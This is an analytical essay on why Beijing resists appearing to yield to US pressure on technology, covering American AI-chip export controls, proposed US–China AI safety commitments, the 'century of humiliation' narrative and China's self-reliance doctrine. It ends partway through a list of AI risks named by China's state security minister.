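# Beijing's aversion to appearing to yield to American pressure on technology

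## American technology restrictions, AI risk talks and how Beijing decides

China's leaders have long resisted agreements that could look like submission to the United States. They resist most strongly over technology, because Washington restricts what Chinese firms may buy and Chinese officials describe those restrictions at home as an attempt to hold the country back. This resistance now matters for artificial intelligence, because the two governments have begun to discuss the risks of very capable AI systems while the United States tightens China's supply of the chips that run them. Some safety commitments would probably be politically easy for Beijing to accept and others very difficult, depending partly on what they require of China and partly on whether accepting them would look like yielding to American pressure.

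### How the American restrictions work

An export control is a government rule that bans, or requires a licence for, the sale of goods, software or services to named countries or firms, or for named uses. The controls relevant here are issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Many apply to products, so that shipping a chip above a certain performance to China requires a licence. Others apply to buyers, such as those on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and organisations that suppliers may not provide with American-controlled goods without a licence. For years the list applied only to the firms it named. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but in November 2025, after trade talks with China, it suspended the extension for a year, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends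 "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

Another tool, the foreign direct product rule, extends American controls to goods that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under American law if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip plant does. Washington used these tools against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei before it restricted AI chips as a class.

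The object of the newer controls is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from advanced chips. The main steps were these:

- 7 October 2022. BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, of computers containing them and of certain chipmaking equipment, by its own account in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- 17 October 2023. BIS tightened the 2022 rules. It began to judge chips by performance density instead of the speed of their connections to other chips, widened licensing to 43 countries to catch transshipment, and put 13 more organisations on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).
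- 2 December 2024. New rules covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and reached more goods made outside the United States, as the law firm Covington set out in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS added 140 names to the Entity List at the same time, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).
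- January 2025. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and also controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of leading AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.
- 13 January 2026. BIS loosened one control. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) it said that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security conditions.
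- 16 November 2026. BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

Remote access means using chips in somebody else's data centre, usually by renting time on them. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could still rent them in Malaysia, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The November rule closes much of that route. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*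 (2026). BIS calculates that measure from how many operations a chip performs per second and how many bits each operation handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that the threshold equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered in America and files monthly reports.

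China has a lot to lose if Washington enforces all this. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). The day after the rule, investors sold shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI and bought shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, expecting demand to shift to domestic chips.

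Beijing replied on 17 November, two days before President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it suppressed China's high-tech industries, the newspaper reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

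The language was largely stock. In its reply to the December 2024 rules, the Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024). Beijing banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States that same month. But in November 2026 much the same language preceded an unusually warm summit, so official indignation is a poor guide to what Beijing will do next.

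### What Washington and others have asked for on AI risk

Possible safety commitments range from holding talks to accepting limits on what China may build. They are listed here by how much Beijing would have to reveal or give up, which may not match how much each would hurt it politically.

1. Talks. Officials meet and describe the risks they see. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).
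2. An incident channel. Each government warns the other of serious AI accidents or attacks through an agreed line. Washington and Beijing agreed to create one in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI).
3. Exchange of testing practice. Each side explains how it checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It need not hand over the model or the results.
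4. Human control of weapons. Both governments promise that a person will take part in decisions to use force. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on this for major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
5. Disclosure of models or compute. Beijing would report what its leading developers are training, or how many advanced chips they run and where.
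6. Inspection. Outsiders would check such reports inside Chinese laboratories and data centres.
7. A capability limit. Beijing would accept a rule that caps, slows or pauses the development of more powerful models, for instance through a ceiling on compute.

The two governments have announced nothing that covers the last three items on the list. Even the incident channel needs arrangements that neither side had in place when it agreed to the idea. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution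 expected a focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An alert of either sort would require Beijing to admit to a foreign rival that something had gone wrong in China, so the channel is a more difficult request than its place near the top of the list suggests.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Other analysts said that even a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough for the following round.

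### Who decides in Beijing

Xi heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. He also leads the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, which had seven members after the 2022 party congress. A concession to Washington on an issue as prominent as AI would almost certainly need his approval, whichever ministry announced it.

The ministries negotiate, carry out decisions and explain them publicly. The Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy and answers foreign reporters at regular briefings. The Commerce Ministry administers China's own export controls and takes part in the trade talks. The AI dialogue has so far run through the same trade channel. Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. As a result, the officials who discuss AI accidents with the Americans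 also answer to the officials who bargain over tariffs and minerals.

The party's Publicity Department directs the propaganda system, which shapes how the Chinese public learns the result of a negotiation. The system includes the state news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, which publishes the more combative *Global Times*. Its role matters because a commitment that Chinese media present as Xi's own proposal has a different political meaning from the same commitment presented as an American demand. The party has far more say over that presentation inside China than outside it.

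Outsiders see very little of how these bodies reach a decision, and the Standing Committee does not publish its debates. In November 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration's disagreements were public. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule, and Trump acknowledged the tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If Chinese ministries argued that week over whether to retaliate, they did so in private.

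Analysts infer Beijing's motives from timing, wording and the speaker's rank, and they can reach different conclusions about the same act. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) linked Xi's restraint after the chip rule to his wish for stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, attributed it to Chinese officials' wish to protect their access to the president, after they had seen that a divided administration was producing the new curbs. Both explanations are plausible, and both may be right. No public document would settle the question, and the same is true of most claims about why Beijing accepts or refuses anything.

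### Yielding and appearing to yield

A government yields in substance when it gives up something of value, or drops a threat, under pressure. It appears to yield when people at home or abroad think it changed course because Washington demanded it, whatever it actually gave up. One often happens without the other, as with the minerals ban.

China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and dominates several related materials. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi struck a trade truce, and the suspension was to lapse on 27 November 2026. Letting it lapse would have been the easiest countermeasure available, since it required no action, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures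 a week earlier. But on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In substance, Beijing showed considerable restraint. *The Business Times* had described a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. If that description is right, Beijing kept to the bargain even though Washington had just broken it.

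Very little of this looked like yielding. The ministry extended an existing policy, so there was no visible change of course. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) ran to three paragraphs and omitted the chip rule. The extension was also short and easy to reverse. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. The truce also brings tariff relief, which gave Beijing a separate reason to extend, and outsiders cannot tell how much the chip rule influenced the decision.

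China can also appear to have yielded when it has given up nothing. This would happen if Chinese regulators had already planned to make developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and an American official then announced the new requirement as a victory for American pressure.

There are four competing explanations for why Chinese leaders care so much about appearing to yield to American pressure. The first is historical memory. The party teaches that foreign powers forced unequal treaties on a weak China during the "century of humiliation" from 1839 to 1949, and a concession under American pressure invites comparison with those treaties. The second is self-reliance, Xi's policy of making critical technology at home, under which any agreement that leaves a foreign government with leverage over Chinese technology looks like a strategic mistake. The third is that the party uses nationalism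 as a political tool, stirring it up or calming it as needed, and has to reckon with the anger it has encouraged. The fourth is relative power. If the United States is ahead in AI, a limit on further progress could keep China in second place, and Beijing would then have reason to refuse it however tactfully Washington asked.

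## The view that yielding would repeat a national humiliation

The Communist Party bases part of its claim to govern on having ended a period when foreign powers dictated terms to China. On this view, a leader who accepted American terms on technology would damage that claim and let his critics accuse him of repeating the humiliation that most Chinese adults under fifty learned about at school.

### The century of humiliation

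In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had brought to Guangzhou. Britain went to war and won easily. Under the Treaty of Nanjing (1842) the Qing empire ceded Hong Kong island, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. Later agreements, including one with the United States in 1844, exempted foreigners from trial in Chinese courts and stopped China from setting its own tariffs. Chinese historians call these treaties unequal because China made nearly all the concessions, under threat of force.

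British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860, and Japan took Taiwan in 1895. In 1901, after foreign armies had put down the Boxer uprising, China agreed to pay 450 million taels of silver and to let foreign troops stay in the capital. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded much of the rest of the country from 1937. The United States and Britain gave up their legal privileges in China in 1943, in treaties with the Nationalist government. But Communist Party histories end the century of humiliation in 1949, when the Communists overthrew that government.

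Chinese officials who dealt with foreign powers could become targets of public anger. In 1919 the powers at the Versailles peace conference gave Germany's rights in Shandong province to Japan. Student protesters in Beijing burned the house of Cao Rulin, an official they blamed for earlier deals with Japan, and China's delegates refused to sign the treaty. The Communist Party traces its origins to these protests, known as the May Fourth Movement.

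The party sums up the lesson of the period in a slogan, *luohou jiuyao aida* ("backward countries get beaten"). In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory*, Wang (2008) records that the party has used it to justify arms development, the nuclear programme and crewed spaceflight. Anyone who accepts the slogan has reason to fear falling behind again, above all in technology, because British steamships and guns decided the First Opium War.

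### How the memory became a school subject

The party did not always teach the period this way. Under Mao Zedong, historians wrote about class struggle and Communist victories, and blamed China's decline mainly on corrupt Qing and Nationalist rulers. Zheng Wang, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, cites a finding by the scholar William Callahan that the National Library of China has no record of any new book about "national humiliation" published in China between 1947 and 1990.

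The change came after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. Within days Deng Xiaoping told the commanders that the party's biggest mistake of the decade had been in education, because it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". In March 1991 the new party leader, Jiang Zemin, wrote to the education minister that all students from kindergarten to university should learn modern Chinese history. Officials turned the letter into formal instructions that August and gave schools three years to change their curriculum.

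New textbooks appeared in 1992. Modern Chinese history became compulsory in high school, with 99 class hours over two semesters. Applicants for science and engineering degrees did not sit a history paper in the university entrance examination, but they had to study the subject too because the authorities added it to their politics paper. The new textbooks also had different heroes. Mao-era books had condemned the Qing general Zuo Zongtang for suppressing the Taiping rebellion, a vast peasant rising, but the new ones honoured him for resisting Russia in Xinjiang. Wang calls the overall change a shift from a "victor narrative" to a "victimization narrative" that blames the West for China's suffering.

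In 1994 the party extended the campaign to all of society. The next year the government named 100 national "demonstration bases" for patriotic education. Forty of them commemorate conflicts with foreign countries, including 20 for the war with Japan and seven for the Opium Wars. Counting provincial and county sites, Wang estimated a total of more than 10,000. Callahan, whom Wang quotes, interprets the campaign as an attempt by the leaders to redirect young people's protest from the government towards foreigners. The timing fits that interpretation, though the party wrote of cohesion and pride in its own outline.

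In October 2023, the standing committee of China's legislature passed the Patriotic Education Law, which turned these party instructions into legal duties. The law covers families and online platforms as well as schools. It requires local governments to mark anniversaries such as the 1937 Nanjing massacre and forbids denying or glorifying wars of aggression.

The effect of this teaching on opinions is hard to determine. Wang did not try to measure how much the campaign contributed to nationalism, but he argues that it found a sympathetic audience because many Chinese had already heard the same stories from parents and grandparents. Later researchers have tested the effect by reminding survey respondents of past humiliation.

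### Why a technology concession would be costly

At the party's eightieth anniversary in 2001, Jiang said its achievements included abrogating the unequal treaties and ending what he called "the history of humiliating diplomacy". Wang points out that Jiang and other leaders avoided mentioning the party's own disasters, such as the famine of the late 1950s. A party that justifies its rule this way can survive a good deal of failure at home. Signing an agreement that resembled an unequal treaty would be more dangerous, because it would undo an achievement the party claims is permanent.

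An agreement on advanced technology would recall the official history of national humiliation in two ways. The demand comes from a stronger foreign power, and it concerns technological backwardness, which supposedly invited the earlier attacks on China. Opponents inside the party could attack the agreement without mastering the details of chips or model testing. They could compare it with the treaties of 1842 or 1901, and almost everyone would understand.

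The comparison would fit some AI safety commitments much better than others. American inspectors in a Shanghai data centre would be a reminder of the foreigners who once lived in that city under their own laws. A ceiling on Chinese compute would look like a promise to stay backward, particularly if Washington kept the right to build more. But an incident channel that required both governments to give each other the same warnings would have little in common with the Treaty of Nanjing. So even if the argument from memory is entirely right, it is a reason to expect trouble only over terms that are one-sided, that Washington has visibly forced on China, or that give foreigners powers on Chinese soil.

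### "Chokepoint" technology

The Chinese phrase *ka bozi*, to seize by the neck, describes technology that China must import and that a foreign government can cut off. Today it often implies an accusation against Washington. Xi was already using it in August 2013, when he told the Science Ministry to put its greatest effort into the areas where China was held by the neck, according to *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a municipal office's collection of his remarks on science and technology. He was talking about a general gap with developed countries and did not blame a particular one.

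The phrase became much more widely known in 2018. In April the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under the Science Ministry, began a series on technologies that China could not make well enough or in large enough quantities. The 35-article series ran until July, according to The Register's *Revealed*.

A Chinese summary of the series, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in English as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), lists embarrassing gaps in China's technology. China's best lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, worked at 90 nanometres when foreign ones had reached a dozen or so. China made more mobile phones than any other country but could not make their high-end radio components. Many of the suppliers were not American.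 Japan's Canon Tokki dominated the market for machines that make high-end phone displays, and high-quality bearing steel came largely from one American and one Swedish company.

The newspaper's reporters also found many of the causes inside China. According to CSET's analysis of the series, Chinese companies often bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and many inventions by Chinese universities never reached the market.

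The editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, intended all this as self-criticism. China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media* reports that he attacked propaganda about China's "New Four Great Inventions", which include high-speed rail and bike-sharing, at a seminar called "Where Are Our Bottlenecks?" on 21 June 2018. He said the people who hyped such achievements had fooled the leadership, the public and themselves, according to the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*. He also thought the boasting had alarmed Western countries. When the series began, cinemas were showing a propaganda documentary called *Amazing China*. Liu used the language of subjection even in his self-criticism, saying he wanted readers to know where China "is not amazing, and is enslaved to others".

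The South China Morning Post reported that the nationalist *Global Times* praised the speech, while The Diplomat's *Liu Yadong, Mr. Science, and China's Shaky Modernity* (2018) reported that the *Global Times* complained that Liu was extolling Western technology.

Li (2018), a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, wrote that the ZTE affair had woken the whole nation, and accused the American government of using Cold War methods to contain China's high technology. He hoped that scientists would now "sleep on brushwood and taste gall". The phrase comes from the story of a king in the fifth century BC who lived in discomfort for years to remind himself of a humiliating defeat, and finally destroyed the state that had beaten him. Li's practical advice was milder, as he said that China could not replace all of its imported chips, on which it was spending over $260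 billion a year, and did not need to.

By September 2020, with Washington cutting Huawei off from foreign-made chips, the accusation had become much more prominent. Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke of turning America's "chokehold" list into a list of research tasks. An article that month on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2020) presented items from the *Science and Technology Daily* series as part of this American list, although the newspaper had drawn them up to criticise China. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of *Global Times*, hosted a discussion of which fields could withstand an American technology blockade.

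The accusation was also becoming more accurate. In 2018 the United States punished one company for export violations, but from October 2022 it restricted advanced chips for China as a whole. American analysts had read the Chinese list by then, and a Chinese reader would have been right to suspect that Washington was studying the country's weak points. In May 2022 Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, attached the full list to his Senate Intelligence Committee testimony, *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance*, as evidence of where China was vulnerable to sanctions and export controls.

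Chinese writers once spoke of chokeholds only to describe China's own weakness. They now also use the term for materials and technology that China could withhold from others, according to the newsletter The Asymmetric.

### Which past Xi and official media invoke

Xi has connected technology with the century of humiliation. On 12 November 2013 he told the party's Central Committee that the Qing rulers had shut the country off and missed the Industrial Revolution, and that Western gunboats, invasion and civil strife had then left China no chance to catch up. He added that China had missed another technological revolution in the 1960s and 1970s because of Mao's Cultural Revolution. Two of the three failures in this account were China's own fault, and Xi was using it to argue for economic reform. Elsewhere, according to Yelena Biberman's chapter in *Analyzing China's Domestic and Foreign Policies*,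 he has argued that failure in science and technology would leave China defenceless against exploitation and aggression.

On 4 March 2013, Xi Jinping complained to a group of scientists about foreign restrictions on technology. He said that everyone had wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but nobody would now that it had developed, because they feared it would grow strong. He did not mention the nineteenth century, and he attributed foreign pressure to China's strength, which nearly reverses the official lesson that weakness invites it.

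While visiting high-tech sites in April 2018, days after the ZTE order, Xi called for self-reliance and praised what China had achieved in industrial isolation during the Cold War, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*. An article on Huanqiu about a state missile and space company opens by boasting that China's space programme has never feared a blockade because it faced one from the start. Both appeal to the memory of China's successful defiance after 1949, of which the party is proud.

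Many statements do not mention the past. In September 2020, for example, Xi told scientists that China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. In their standard complaints about American chip restrictions, the ministries accuse Washington only of breaking present-day rules.

Chinese analysts tend to write about the controls in strategic terms. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025) quotes Li Yan, of a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, who in September 2025 described a long, high-pressure strategic contest and warned against illusions. It also cites Jin Canrong of Renmin University, who that November attributed Beijing's firmer line to China's industrial strength, its hold over rare earths and its discovery that Trump "bullies the weak and fears the strong". Jin's last point partly echoes the old slogan, though he drew it from recent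 trade disputes.

These examples cannot show how often officials invoke humiliation. A collection of remarks on science will leave out much of what Xi says about history, and a Chinese audience may make the comparison without prompting. Still, if the memory of humiliation were the main reason for resisting American controls, officials would probably mention it more when discussing them.

### Whether the memory drives decisions

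Rogers (2014), a retired American ambassador who reviewed Wang's later book on the same subject, accepted its account of how the party built the humiliation narrative. But he disputed the book's central claim, because he thought it "simply not credible" that the propagandists who had built the narrative were then guided by it in foreign policy.

The ages of China's leaders give Rogers some support. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee chosen in 2022 were at school long before 1991, at a time when textbooks still celebrated class struggle, so the patriotic education campaign cannot have shaped them as children. They may still have learned about the Opium Wars at home, or feel strongly about them anyway.

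Wang's partial answer, taken from the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane, is that an idea built into rules and institutions can constrain policy even if nobody sincerely believes it. A cynical leader still has to deal with younger officials, editors and citizens who passed those examinations. This version of the argument seems more plausible to me. It treats humiliation as a political risk that leaders weigh, which is a weaker claim than saying it decides what they want.

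Leaders can also change how politically damaging it is to yield. In *China's Self-Defeating Nationalism*, published first in *Foreign Affairs* and then in Majalla, Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist in Chinese nationalism, argued that repeated appeals to historical grievances may limit the party's later options by strengthening the public's desire for vindication. But she also thought that control of propaganda and education gave Beijing considerable room to make compromise less damaging.

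Chinese leaders have also used this history to defend compromise. When Deng opened special economic zones to foreign investors, critics compared them with the old treaty-port concessions. In 1984 Deng offered an equally patriotic account of the past, arguing that centuries of isolation had left China poor, backward and ignorant, so returning to it would be more dangerous than staying open.

China's entry into the World Trade Organization is a harder test, because the concessions were large and Washington had openly demanded them. In April 1999 the United States published terms that Premier Zhu Rongji had offered, and critics in China likened them to the Twenty-One Demands, Japan's ultimatum of 1915. The next month NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and by Wang's account about 100,000 protesters converged on the American embassy in Beijing. If the memory of humiliation could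 prevent an agreement with the United States, it should have prevented this one, but Beijing signed that November. Jiang, who had ordered the teaching of national humiliation in 1991, took China into the organization in December 2001, a few months after his speech about the end of humiliating diplomacy.

He could present membership as a way for China to grow rich and strong, in line with the slogan about backwardness. Beijing could probably describe an exchange of safety testing methods the same way, since Chinese developers might learn from it. A ceiling on compute would be much harder to describe in those terms.

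## The view that resistance follows from the self-reliance doctrine

On this view, Beijing resists American demands on technology because most of them would prolong China's dependence on foreigners. Chinese leaders could have decided to join the World Trade Organization, and could refuse a ceiling on compute today, by considering only which choice would make China stronger. Pride and the memory of the Opium Wars add little to the explanation, because leaders unmoved by either would refuse the same demands.

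The best evidence for this view is that the United States behaves in much the same way. It has no century of humiliation to avenge, yet it has spent heavily to escape its dependence on Chinese minerals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that both countries want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. If two countries with such different histories want the same thing, history is probably not the main reason they want it.

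Chinese policy has also been steady while American policy has changed repeatedly. In 2025 alone, Washington banned and then restored sales of chip-design software, and let Nvidia sell China a weaker AI chip in return for a share of the revenue. Duchâtel and colleagues found that Chinese analysts treated these changes as tactics within a long campaign of containment, and expected China to keep building its own chip industry even if the controls were eased. If Beijing were acting mainly out of wounded pride, it would presumably relax its pursuit of self-reliance somewhat when Washington relaxed the controls.

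### Self-reliance before the export controls

Mao Zedong's term for self-reliance was *zili gengsheng*, roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". It became a Communist slogan in the 1940s, when Nationalist and Japanese forces blockaded the party's base at Yan'an and soldiers there had to grow their own food. The doctrine allowed for outside help. Mao said in 1945 that the party hoped for foreign aid but could not depend on it, and in the 1950s his government took a great deal of aid from the Soviet Union. In 1960 Moscow withdrew more than a thousand specialists within weeks. China tested an atomic bomb without them in 1964, and Chinese officials still cite the test as proof that the country can manage alone.

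China was poor and technically backward when Mao died, and Deng Xiaoping's government set out to buy, copy and learn from foreign technology. By 2006 the leadership thought this had gone too far. A national science plan that year aimed to cut China's reliance on foreign technology to below 30% by 2020. In 2015 *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan covering ten sectors, set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home within a decade. Xi warned in April 2016 that an internet company that depends on foreigners for its core components is building a house on someone else's foundations. Duchâtel and colleagues call that image the motto of the approach.

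All of this came before the United States cut off ZTE in 2018. American sanctions made an existing policy far more urgent, and they persuaded Chinese companies that had happily bought foreign parts to take it seriously. Some scholars, including Zhao and Yin, mistakenly describe self-reliance as a reaction to the sanctions. *China's Strategic Response to U.S. Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* (Abdullah, Muhamad and Roslam, 2026) summarises their 2019 article.

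Xi's version of the slogan is *keji zili ziqiang*, "self-reliance and self-strengthening in science and technology". *Ziqiang*, self-strengthening, was also the slogan of the Qing officials who built arsenals and shipyards after Britain and France defeated China in 1860. The policy may be a sensible response to dependence, but Xi's wording recalls the century of humiliation, which makes the two motives harder to separate.

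### Wording, money and institutions under Xi

The party turned the slogan into a programme in these steps:

- October 2020. The Central Committee, the body of about 200 senior officials that meets roughly once a year, declared self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" for national development. The resulting 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–25) called for spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year.
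- October 2022. At the 20th Party Congress, Xi made "high-level" technological self-reliance a goal for 2035 and told the party to win the battle for core technologies. The congress opened nine days after BIS restricted advanced chips, but officials had been drafting his report for months, so the passage can hardly have been a reply to the new rules.
- March 2023. The party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to set strategy and coordinate the ministries. The Science Ministry became its working office and handed several of its own programmes to other departments. This put technology policy more firmly under the party's direct control.
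- May 2024. The government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, which was slightly more than the first two phases combined.
- October 2025. The Central Committee's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30) called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other fields. The legislature approved the plan the following March.

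A few months before the new plan's adoption, Duchâtel and colleagues listed chip targets for it, including annual chip sales above 2.4 trillion yuan, half of the world's capacity for older types of chip by 2030, and breakthroughs in chips at 3 to 5 nanometres, close to the most advanced now in production. These targets may be optimistic, since only semiconductors, of the ten *Made in China 2025* sectors, missed the government's targets. Abdullah and colleagues found that China still depended on foreign inputs for advanced chipmaking, despite successes in narrower technologies.

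Xi applied the doctrine to AI at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. At these sessions, an academic lectures the party's two dozen top officials and Xi then gives instructions. He said that China still had weaknesses in AI theory and core technology, and called for self-reliance, a focus on practical uses, and a national effort on high-end chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought risks as unprecedented as its opportunities, and told officials to set up systems for early warning and emergency response. He said China should "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence" (translated by Cowhig, 2026).

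By using the word "governance," Xi extended self-reliance from making parts to making rules. An official could quote that sentence against an American safety proposal without mentioning chips.

Later programmes have mostly aimed to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The premier promised to expand it in his annual work report in March 2026, according to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026). AI-related industries are supposed to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Beijing judges some officials partly by such targets, which gives them a practical reason to dislike anything that slows AI down.

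### "Development is the greatest security"

Xi used a version of this sentence at an Asian security summit in Shanghai on 21 May 2014. "For most Asian countries, development means the greatest security," he said, and he called development the "master key" to the region's security problems (Xi 2014, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, official English text). He was talking about poverty, trade and regional disputes. A few lines earlier, he had said that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition for development, so he was not arguing that growth should come before security.

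The speech was partly aimed at the United States. Xi criticised military alliances directed at third parties and said that Asians should look after Asia's security. The Jamestown Foundation's *Development is the Key to Peace* described the sentence as a new definition of security that treated territorial conflicts as secondary to trade and economic integration. China's neighbours had reason to think this definition favoured China, which had the region's largest economy and several of the territorial claims.

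People who quote the line tend to drop "for most Asian countries", and some reverse it. In October 2026, an interview with the scientist Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, ran under a headline saying that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity (Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026)). It is unclear who first reversed the sentence. Gong's position was more moderate than the headline. He argued that nobody should stop developing AI while waiting for absolute safety, and that engineers should build ethical rules into their designs.

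Both versions are more persuasive in Chinese than in English because *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". An English speaker can say that a pause would make AI safer and the country less secure. In Chinese, that is a conflict between two kinds of *anquan*, and the person who wants the pause has no separate word for safety.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Most of the prominent Chinese replies put development first. Chen Gang, the party secretary of Guangxi, told Southeast Asian ministers that risk was no reason to give AI up and that countries must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). NOWnews' *放緩AI恐慌？* reported that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks the Americans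 described and ought to speed up until they could. Xu also said that China had to become self-sufficient in chips. Huawei makes China's leading AI chips and could not keep up with demand, so he had a commercial interest in both opinions.

The computer scientist Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development was what mattered and that vague fears did not justify restrictions. But he made an exception for systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits their designers set, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of South China Morning Post reporting. The exception is significant because such systems are a large part of what worries Amodei, and a rule against them would limit what AI may do without capping compute. However, Gao was speaking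 as an adviser, and a developer might not know that a system could change its goals until after building it.

### The State Security minister's article

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published a long article by Chen on AI. He wanted China to quickly build a system to prevent and control AI risk. Bloomberg called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology. Chen did not mention the American appeals, and Bloomberg saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the article's timing with them (Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026)).

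Chen listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ (2026) reproduced at length:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the party's rule.
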